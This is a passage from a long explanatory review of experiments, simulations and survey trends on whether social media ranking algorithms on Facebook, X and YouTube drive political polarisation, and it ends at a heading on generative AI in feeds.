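| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From opposing sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

On a typical day, people with the changed feed saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143. This drop was large (0.77 standard deviations), but participants partly made up for it by reacting to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate.

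The researchers measured eight political attitudes after the election, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and beliefs about election fraud. None changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight attitudes.

The study was large enough to reliably detect an effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019. If each standard deviation of exposure shifted party feeling by 0.05, as in the earlier example, the experiment should have produced an effect of about 0.04, twice that minimum. It detected no effect, so the true effect of like-minded posts over three months is probably smaller than in the example. The researchers also found no group that was more susceptible. They tested 272 effects on subgroups, such as people who had previously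 seen the most like-minded content, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

One likely reason is that people saw little politics on Facebook, where political posts made up 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed. People also get political information from television and from each other, so a big change to the feed may only slightly change what they hear overall. Most participants had also used Facebook for years, so three months might not be long enough to undo any effects it had already had on them.

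Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the study of chronological feeds showed that the company's algorithms have "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs", according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* objected that Meta and some headlines presented the findings as causal evidence that algorithms do not harm democracy. Clegg's statement goes further than the evidence, because Guess and colleagues tested the effect of removing existing users' ranked feeds for three months during an election. Their study did not test how ranking affects new users or what effects it has over a decade.

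### Did Meta's emergency measures spoil the comparison?

Another objection is that the control group's feed changed during the experiment. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, intended to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset on views of articles from more than a thousand news outlets. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

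Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures might explain about half of that gap. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, there were about 59 in the ranked feed. If the measures had cut such posts by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, an ordinary ranked feed would have contained 59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78, which is still 22 per cent fewer than the chronological feed.

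The calculation is only a guide because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. The drop came after 3 November, nearly six weeks into the experiment, which suggests the measures explain less than half of the gap. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that election misinformation may have surged at the time, which would have hidden part of the measures' effect.

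Bagchi and colleagues' criticism is weaker when applied to political attitudes, because they have no data on opinions. They show that the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had made unusually cautious. Facebook's ordinary ranking might have affected opinions more. The original team replied that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, the ADM+S Centre reported. *Science*, which published the study, printed an editorial warning that the emergency measures may have influenced the study's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

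The episode also exposed a problem for any experiment that depends on a platform: platforms do not have to register changes to their ranking. The researchers had registered their plans in advance to show that they had not adjusted their analysis to fit the results, but Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect, or what each one did.

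### Leaving Facebook altogether

Deactivation experiments remove friends, groups and advertisements as well as the ranking, so they can show whether Facebook as a whole affects people, but they can't isolate the role of its algorithm. The results also seem to depend on what people do with the time they would have spent on Facebook.

| Experiment | Time off Facebook | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
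| United States, 2018 | A month | Lower |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | About a week | Higher, between ethnic groups |
| United States, 2020 | Six weeks | No significant effect |
| France, 2022 | Several weeks | No significant effect |

Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow ran the 2018 experiment before the midterm elections. People who gave up Facebook became less polarised on policy issues, but their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. People often wrongly cite the study as proof that Facebook makes Americans hate each other.

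In Bosnia, participants who left Facebook during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide developed worse attitudes towards other ethnic groups. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the researchers suggested that people who stayed had seen members of other groups express regret, while those who left talked about the atrocities mainly with members of their own group. If so, Facebook was the more mixed setting, and leaving it moved people closer to an echo chamber.

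The American experiment of 2020, part of the Meta collaboration, was much larger, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users. Its effects on issue and affective polarisation were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. In France, deactivation made people somewhat happier and less well informed, but did not change their feelings about political or social groups.

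### Slanted recommendations on an imitation YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and recommendations, so they could change what people were recommended without YouTube's help. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, some people got balanced recommendations and others got recommendations that favoured one side of a policy debate. The slanted recommendations influenced which videos people chose, but had little consistent effect on their policy views.

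The design does well at separating the effect of the platform's suggestions from the viewer's own taste, which researchers auditing YouTube could not do. But each participant used the site only briefly. The experiments are good evidence that brief exposure to one-sided recommendations rarely changes anyone's mind, but much weaker evidence about people who watch for years.

### Hiding hostile posts on X

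The experiments so far changed which sources people saw or the order of posts in their feeds. A feed might instead affect people through its tone. If hostile posts cause the harm, removing a third of all like-minded content would be a poor test, since most of that content is harmless.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted those posts directly. *Science* published the work in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers did not need X's permission, because participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed on their own computers. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out that experiments on platform features generally need the company's cooperation,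 which companies rarely give.

The extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to a server, where a large language model checked the political posts for eight features. These included hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The system treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. About one post in ten met that standard.

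The study ran in July and August 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then spent seven days moving hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants rated the other party's supporters on a 100-degree feeling thermometer before the experiment and the day after it ended.

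| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The results for Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but these differences disappeared by the final survey. Nearly three-quarters said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

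The two intervals nearly reach zero, so the size of each effect is very uncertain. The result is more credible because the two halves of the experiment moved feelings in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. Oddly, though, adding a quarter more hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nine-tenths of them. Perhaps adding hostile posts matters more than removing them, or perhaps the small samples made two different effects look alike.

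Piccardi and colleagues describe their effects as equivalent to about three years of change in affective polarisation. The calculation compares the experiment with the long-term trend in American surveys. Their figures imply that feelings towards the other party have cooled by around 0.7 degrees a year, so

2.11 degrees ÷ 0.7 degrees a year ≈ 3 years.

This conversion expresses the size of the effect and does not mean that a week with a better feed reversed three years of the national trend. The trend describes a lasting change across the whole country, while the researchers questioned a selected group of X users one day after the experiment and did not test whether the effect persisted. Converting both ends of the confidence interval gives a range from under three months to nearly six years. Because the trend is slow, almost any detectable change on the thermometer will sound large when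 expressed in years, including this one of two degrees on a 100-point scale.

The participants were also likely to show a large effect. All used X in a desktop browser, and the researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5 per cent political, about a quarter of those they screened. Stray and colleagues' larger test of alternative rankings, described in the previous section, ran for months on three platforms and reduced the gap between the parties by only 1.5 degrees. If such effects built up over weeks, that longer test should have produced a bigger change, although it used different rankings.

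The experiment shows that hostile posts can affect people's feelings about the other party, but it did not test whether X's ranking makes those feelings worse. To test that, researchers would have to compare X's ranked feed with an unranked one.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two feeds X users could choose between in 2023, the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use one of the feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks between July and September that year. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

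Before the study, 76 per cent of participants had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. Some kept their usual feed and others switched, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. They measured the effect of turning the ranking on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed. About 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, so the intention-to-treat figures slightly understate the effect of using that feed.

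| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched | Started ranked, stayed | Started ranked, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

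Turning the ranking on moved people to the right on all of these measures, while turning it off made almost no difference. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the first group moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the distribution past about 5 per cent of the others. The second group moved an estimated 0.02 to the right, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, which rules out an equal shift of 0.12 to the left.

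Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other one (affective polarisation), with both estimates within 0.01 standard deviations of zero. The ranking did change, at least a little, what people thought about inflation, immigration or the war in Ukraine. Mainly Republicans and independents changed their views, while Democrats hardly did, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

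Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why turning the ranking off would not reverse the effect of turning it on. The ranked feed showed people posts by strangers, especially political activists. News organisations' posts made up 11 per cent of the ranked feed, compared with 27 per cent of the chronological one. Some users who had switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those users later went back to the chronological feed.

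To test this, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the study, whichever feed they had been using. Using the ranked feed had evidently changed the chronological one too. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, posts by conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common in it for those who had spent seven weeks using the ranked feed than for those who had not.

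The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the evidence for the effect itself. Only 556 of the people who started with the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, and only 599 participants from both groups provided data on their feeds at the end. The researchers also never turned the ranking on for anyone and then off again. They inferred that its influence lasts because a different set of people, who had used the ranked feed before the study, didn't change their opinions after it was turned off.

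The researchers warn that people who started on the chronological feed may differ from those who started on the algorithmic one. The study assigned feeds at random, but participants had chosen their original feed or never changed the default. Those originally on the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. People who deliberately avoid the ranking might react to it more strongly than others.

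The table gives some support for a lasting effect. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranking held views close to those of people who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the long-term users' views had shifted earlier and stayed there, but also if people with those views were more likely to accept the default feed.

### Do the experiments contradict each other?

The results look less contradictory when set out by outcome.

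| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Party feeling | Policy and news opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | No significant effect | No significant effect on issue polarisation |
| Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing | One-third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No significant effect | No significant effect |
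| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts (X) | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or cooler | Not a main outcome |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on (X) | 7 weeks | No significant effect | 0.12 SD to the right |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off (X) | 7 weeks | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The two experiments that turned ranking off had consistent results, even though they involved different companies and were almost three years apart. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the Meta study may have found no effect because ranking had already affected its participants. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, also called the two sets of results "complementary rather than contradictory", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*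 (2026).

This argument can explain the result for chronological feeds, but it works less well for like-minded sources. In that experiment, Facebook moved down posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups that people already followed, without relying on them to unfollow anyone. Attitudes still did not change, and lasting changes in whom people follow can't explain why. Participants' opinions might have been too settled to reverse, but that is a different explanation and would be hard to test on people who have used Facebook for a decade.

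Deactivation is a similar test, since people who leave Facebook stop seeing the accounts they follow there. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may be why leaving a platform has had political effects when turning off its ranking has not. This explanation fits the American experiment of 2018, but fits poorly with the larger one of 2020 and the French one of 2022, which found no significant effect on polarisation.

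Differences between the platforms probably matter at least as much. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw. Facebook's feed in 2020 also came mainly from friends, groups and pages the user had chosen, so turning off its ranking changed the order of posts more than their sources. X added posts from strangers, many of them activists. A ranking system has more opportunity to change political opinions if it shows people political posts from sources that are new to them.

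The timing may have helped too. In the last weeks of a presidential campaign, most people have made up their minds about the candidates. In the summer of 2023, prosecutors were still bringing new charges against Trump, and many people had probably not yet decided what to think of them.

The studies also measured opinion in different ways. A feed that moves everyone the same distance in the same direction leaves issue polarisation unchanged. Suppose Democrats average 3 and Republicans 7 on a ten-point scale, and ranking moves both groups half a point to the right. They now average 3.5 and 7.5, still 4 points apart. The shift would show up in a measure of conservatism but not in a measure of polarisation. This can be only part of the explanation, because Democrats on X hardly moved, which would push the parties slightly further apart.

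The kind of post that researchers changed explains the different results better than the length of the experiments does. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts. In the experiment on like-minded sources, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of the feed, so it barely tested whether hostility makes people dislike the other party. Length explains little, because the three-month studies found smaller effects than the seven-day one.

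The experiments show at most that changing whose posts people see, or putting posts in chronological order, does little to how people feel about political parties within three months, while changing how hostile the posts are can shift those feelings slightly for at least a day. The evidence that ranking affects policy opinions comes mostly from one careful experiment on 1,206 users of one platform in one summer, which nobody has yet repeated elsewhere.

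Repeating the experiment on X would now be difficult, because the company has rewritten its ranking system and ranks the "Following" feed too. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger argues that one-off field experiments are less valuable than he once believed, because platforms change so quickly that the findings go out of date. That seems too pessimistic about general findings, such as the greater effect of hostile posts, which several experiments on different versions of a platform could confirm. But his caution is fair for the exact figure of 0.12 and its direction, because a later version of X's ranking, or another company's, might move people to the left or not at all.

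### Effects that experiments on individuals miss

Even a perfect experiment of this kind has a blind spot, because it changes the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone around them carries on as before. A simple model shows what is missing:

change in a person's opinion = a × change in her own feed + b × change in everyone else's feeds.

The experiment changes only one participant's feed, so it measures a, the effect of that change on her opinions. If the platform changed its ranking for everybody, the effect on her would be a + b, where b is the effect of changing other people's feeds. Suppose a is 0.02 standard deviations and b is 0.10. The experiment would find an effect close to zero, although changing the whole platform would shift opinion by 0.12. It would also find 0.02 if b were zero or negative, so we can't infer anything about b from a null result.

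Such an effect can come from authors who learn to write what the ranking rewards, as the previous section explained, and also from conversation. If Dana's colleagues pick up an argument from their feeds and repeat it at lunch, she hears it whichever feed researchers have given her. Journalists and politicians may matter even more. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that both groups use X heavily and carry its arguments into newspapers and parliamentary debates, where they reach people who have never opened the app. Both halves of an experiment would then read those arguments in the same newspapers. For similar reasons, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) criticises the use of the Meta experiments to rule out effects on society.

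Averages can also hide rare but serious effects. If a ranking system drove one user in 10,000 to political violence, that would be about 23,000 of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in 2020. The experiment on like-minded sources changed the feeds of about 11,700 people, so it would have prevented roughly one case, too few to notice.

Researchers could measure effects that spread between people by changing the feeds of whole towns and comparing them with other towns. That would capture what neighbours and local newspapers pass on, but it would need a platform's cooperation. It would still miss effects that travel through national politics, because those would reach the comparison towns too.

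## Would echo chambers form without ranking?

Experiments on feeds begin with people who already follow certain accounts and whose clicks have trained a ranking system. Researchers mostly use models to study how a feed becomes one-sided, because they can simulate a platform from its first day, with or without ranking.

### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a user clicks on 60 per cent of the type A posts she sees and 40 per cent of the type B posts. Her app starts with an even mix and then divides each new feed in proportion to her clicks on the last one. Of the first 100 posts, she clicks on 30 of type A and 20 of type B, so 60 of the next 100 are type A. She then clicks on 36 of those and 16 of the others, and A's share rises to 36 ÷ 52, or 69 per cent. If a is A's current share,

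next share = 0.6a ÷ (0.6a + 0.4(1 − a)).

The ratio of A to B grows by half with each feed, and the thirteenth feed is more than 99 per cent type A. The table compares this with an app that reserves a fifth of its places for an even mix of A and B and divides the rest according to clicks.

| Feed | All places follow clicks | One-fifth reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% |
| 2nd | 60% | 58% |
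| 3rd | 69% | 64% |
| 4th | 77% | 68% |
| 5th | 84% | 71% |
| Eventually | 100% | 76% |

Reserving places stops the slide, but the feed still settles well above 60 per cent. The app would have to reserve nearly half of its places to bring the feed down to 60 per cent.

The user's tastes never change in this example. The feed narrows because the app measures her taste by counting clicks, without adjusting for how many posts of each type it showed her. If it divided her clicks on each type by the number of posts of that type it showed her, it would get rates of 60 and 40 per cent every time, and A's share would stay at 60 per cent.

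Real systems differ from this in ways that can make a one-sided feed less likely or more likely. They predict how likely a user is to respond to each post, which partly avoids the counting mistake. But they sort posts by score instead of sharing out places, so if every A post scored slightly higher than every B post, A could fill the whole feed at once. In practice, a funny B post will often beat a dull A post. The most doubtful assumption is that her click rates stay the same, since people get bored with repetition and may be persuaded by it.

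Something evidently limits the loop. Unchecked, it would give nearly every long-standing user an almost completely one-sided feed, but like-minded sources supplied about half of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020.

### What happens when tastes and friendships can change

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. It compared several common recommendation methods with an ideal system that knew exactly what each user would enjoy. When a method was trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When it was retrained repeatedly on clicks it had influenced, users' choices kept growing more alike than under the ideal system, but users did not enjoy the items more. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally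 those whose choices had moved closest to those of the user most similar to them.

This differs from polarisation because even randomly paired users became more alike, which would mean fewer differences between camps. Some of the methods also made similar users more alike, so a platform could become more uniform within each party as well as across the whole population. The model supports the claim that feedback narrows what people consume, but it doesn't show them splitting into two sides.

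Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item can be any number, and

probability of a click = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−interest)).

When the user clicks an item, her interest in it typically rises by a small step, and when she sees it without clicking, her interest falls by the same amount. At an interest of 1 she clicks 73 per cent of the time, so her interest usually rises, while at −1 she clicks 27 per cent of the time, so it usually falls. Mild likes and dislikes therefore grow into strong ones.

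Researchers at DeepMind proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in anything she sees repeatedly will eventually become extreme. This happens slowly even with random recommendations, and faster when the system predicts her interests accurately. Adding randomness usually slows it down, but can backfire by helping the system discover what she is most susceptible to. A better safeguard is a growing supply of new items, with a limit on how often the system shows each one. That may work for songs, but it is harder to apply to politics because the same two parties come up every day.

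Jiang and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that interest in a subject reinforces itself. They modelled a single user who has no friends and never permanently loses interest in a subject.

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) models 500 users who influence each other's opinions, which range from −1 to 1. Each user follows about 15 others and also receives ten recommended posts at a time. Users move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and ignore the rest. For example, a user at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.4, 0.6 and −0.5 ignores the last one. If she moves a tenth of the way towards the average of the other two, her opinion becomes 0.23. Users also sometimes unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they like.

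In this model, opinions sometimes split before the network did and sometimes after, even when recommendations were random. When users changed their opinions and their follows at similar rates, recommending posts close to a user's own opinion made the network more likely to split first. If real platforms work this way, an experiment that measures only opinions could miss an early effect of ranking on whom people follow.

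Societies in which the network separated first almost always reached consensus eventually if users could not repost, but many stayed divided if they could. Nobody has yet fitted the model to data from a real platform, and its users can ignore opponents but cannot react against them.

### A platform populated by language models

The users in those models follow one-line rules. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, replaced the rules with a large language model, GPT-4o-mini, which played 500 users. Each had a profile based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, with details such as age, religion and party. Over 10,000 steps, the program picked users at random, and the language model decided whether each would write about a news headline, repost something or follow someone.

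The simulated users overwhelmingly followed their own side. The researchers measured this with

E–I index = (ties between parties − ties within parties) ÷ all ties,

which runs from −1, if everyone follows only their own party, to 1. Its average over five runs was −0.84, which means that about 92 per cent of ties were within a party. Attention was also very unequal, with a tenth of users holding 75 to 80 per cent of all followers and a tenth of posts getting 90 per cent of reposts. Strong partisans attracted slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was close to zero.

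Half of each ten-post timeline came from followed accounts and half from widely reposted posts by strangers, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Larooij and Törnberg are therefore not quite right to describe these results as arising without recommendation algorithms. The version that showed strangers' posts newest first is a better test, and users in it were just as inclined to follow their own party.

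That chronological version was one of six remedies the researchers tried.

| Remedy | Following one's own party | Inequality of attention | Advantage of strong partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | No reduction | Much lower | Higher |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Lower | No measurable change |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
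| Favour empathy and reasoning | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Much lower |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

Chronological order cut the most popular user's followers from about 203 to 56, because popular posts no longer got extra exposure. Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts reduced partisan following the most, but only moved the index from −0.84 to −0.74, leaving about 87 per cent of ties within a party.

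Larooij and Törnberg blame a loop between reposting and following. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the network grows around whoever provokes the most reaction. Ranking can strengthen this loop but isn't needed to start it.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

A language model playing a Republican retiree predicts whom she would follow based on its training text, which includes a lot about how divided Americans are. If the model exaggerates such people's partisanship, the simulated platform will look more segregated than a real one, and every remedy will look weaker. The researchers treat the effects as upper limits because they applied the remedies in extreme forms, but that only holds if real users are at least as partisan as the simulated ones. Two other language models produced the same general patterns, which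 makes it less likely that the results are a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but all three probably learned from similar text.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a study with a co-author at Meta, compared simulated users with real ones. It exposed 13,835 simulated users to real posts from X and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Adding more news had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable human experiment, and of similar size relative to the amount added. This is encouraging but not a hard test, since showing people more news is unlikely to make them engage with less of it. The researchers validated only that treatment against human data, and the largest effect came from a different one, moving news higher in the feed. The comparison also doesn't show whether simulated users choose whom to follow as people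 do.

Simulations can still show that a mechanism is possible, and studies of real people can then look for its parts. Several studies have found such parts on Twitter. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) released automated accounts that behaved identically but started by following different news sources. They found no strong or consistent political bias in Twitter's feed, but what the accounts saw depended heavily on their early connections. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, researchers had bots with a visible political leaning follow randomly chosen users. They found that people helped to sort the network by party when they blocked accounts from the other side. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes research by Zimmerman and colleagues suggesting that people prefer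 to retweet the more extreme members of their own party.

These findings suggest that one-sided feeds can form without ranking, at least on platforms where users choose whom to follow. But *No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit* found no echo chamber on Reddit, where people gather mainly around subjects.

### Does meeting the other side help?

If isolation causes polarisation, contact with opposing views should reduce it. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017 the researchers offered a random selection of these users $11 to follow a bot for a month, without disclosing what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, news organisations and campaign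 groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about its posts.

Republicans invited to follow the liberal bot became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy opinions, or 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which was not statistically significant. These are intention-to-treat effects, which include everyone invited, and only 57 per cent of the Republicans accepted.

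The paper also estimates a much larger effect, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered every question correctly. That estimate is fragile because it is based on 53 people, about a sixth of the invited Republicans, and attributes the whole effect to them. This assumes the bot had no influence on people who followed it but missed a question, which is hard to believe.

Bail and colleagues could not tell why Republicans reacted this way. The Republicans may have disliked the opposing arguments, or become more partisan from seeing more politics of any kind. The messages also came from prominent figures, who are more polarised than ordinary voters, so a month of posts from a moderate neighbour might have had a different effect.

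Other research gives little reason to expect a backlash in general. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the bot experiment with a two-month Facebook experiment, in which news from outlets on the other side reduced affective polarisation. The Facebook experiment used news outlets, while the bot experiment used opinion leaders, and it measured feelings about parties instead of policy views. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, which surveyed users repeatedly, found no clear link between meeting people with different views and changes in polarisation. When Facebook raised the share of posts from opposing sources in its 2020 experiment, attitudes didn't measurably change.

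So contact with opponents does not reliably reduce polarisation. That counts against the simplest echo chamber theory, though isolation could still do harm that a few weeks of exposure cannot undo.

### How contact could sort people into camps

Petter Törnberg, one of the researchers behind the simulated platform, went further in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), arguing that digital media polarise people by connecting them with others outside their local circle. Partisan sorting means that people's opinions and identities increasingly line up with their party, so their party becomes a better guide to their other views.

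A simplified example shows how this could happen even if every conversation ends in agreement. Suppose a city has 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, and all of them support rent control because their neighbours do. A suburb has 40 Democrats and 60 Republicans, and all of them oppose it. Across the two places, 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans are in favour, a gap of 20 points. Everyone then goes online, meets members of their own party from the other place, and adopts the party's majority view. All Democrats now support rent control and all Republicans oppose it, so the gap is 100 points. The city's Republicans now disagree with their Democratic neighbours.

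If the same thing happens with schools, policing and farming, people lose the disagreements within parties and the agreements across them that once softened political conflict. The University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) quotes Törnberg comparing the internet to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where separate groups form, develop strong identities and come into conflict.

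Although the Democrats in this example are listening only to Democrats, as a defender of the echo chamber theory could point out, they became polarised when their small circle of like-minded neighbours widened. The two theories also suggest different remedies. Adding opposing posts to a feed should help if isolation is the problem, but might do nothing, or make matters worse, if people already meet the other side mainly as a rival team.

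Törnberg's evidence for the mechanism is a model, so it needs support from data. *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, an analysis of American surveys from 1952 to 2020, estimated that the sorting of opinions by party could explain 53 to 63 per cent of the rise in affective polarisation since 1980, while the sorting of demographic groups could explain at most 2.5 per cent. This supports the link between sorted opinions and dislike of the other party, but gives much less support to the idea that the internet caused the sorting, because opinions began to line up with party in the 1970s.

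### Trends by age and country

If using social media polarises people, the heaviest users should have become polarised fastest. In *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) combined nine measures of polarisation from American surveys into one index, including feelings about the parties, straight-ticket voting and the consistency of people's opinions. Between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over, and by 0.05 among adults under 40. In 2012, fewer than 20 per cent of the older group used social media, compared with 80 per cent of the younger group. Brown University (2017) reports that the published version, which used eight measures, found the same pattern up to 2016.

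This is strong evidence against the theory that social media was the main cause and worked by polarising its own users. If social media had any such effect on its users, some other influence must have raised polarisation among the oldest group by at least 0.33 more than among the youngest.

Such an influence is possible. Cable television might have polarised older people while social media polarised younger ones. Or polarised young users might have pushed politicians and broadcasters towards the extremes, and older people might have followed. Experiments on individual feeds also miss this kind of spillover. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers accepted that spillovers could increase the internet's role, but thought the spillovers would have to be quite large compared with the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause. The data also end before TikTok became popular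 in the United States and before Facebook changed its weights in 2018.

Comparing countries raises a similar difficulty for the theory, because the internet spread through all rich countries but polarisation did not rise in all of them. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* used 149 surveys from twelve countries over about four decades. In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one grew from 27.4 degrees in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. It also grew in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, but shrank in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. Countries where online news grew faster did not polarise faster. Polarisation among the public was most clearly linked to polarisation among politicians, although the politicians may have been following their voters.

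The trends since 2000 fit the internet theory somewhat better, because the estimates are positive everywhere except Britain and Germany. But some estimates are based on only three surveys, and only the American rise and the German fall are statistically distinguishable from zero. Twelve countries are also too few to test whether the internet polarises people only under certain conditions, such as a two-party system with hostile leaders. The comparison does rule out the idea that wider internet access is enough by itself to increase dislike between parties.

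None of these trends isolates the effect of ranking, because someone who gets news online may go straight to a newspaper's home page. Before 2000, when Facebook did not exist, the gap between the American parties was widening by about 2.8 degrees per decade. Since then it has widened by about 9.3 degrees per decade. Ranked feeds therefore cannot have started the rise, but they could be one reason it sped up.

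## What does generative AI change inside the feed?

In nearly all the research described so far, a ranking system chose among posts that people had made. Generative AI can change both how software chooses posts and where posts come from. Four such changes had reached different stages by December 2026, though people often discuss them as one.

| Change | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LLMs read each post, and the ranking uses what they find | In use on Instagram |
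| A "generative recommender" produces the code of the next item instead of scoring a list | Meta uses a system of this general kind for advertisements |
| Every item in the feed is AI-made | Meta has launched such feeds; OpenAI launched one and closed it |
| A personal agent reads on the user's behalf and reports back | Agents are available, but it is unclear how many people use them to follow the news |

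Critics worry most about a further step, in which the platform makes a post for a single reader. Meta has predicted this but has not built a feed around it.

### Software that reads the posts

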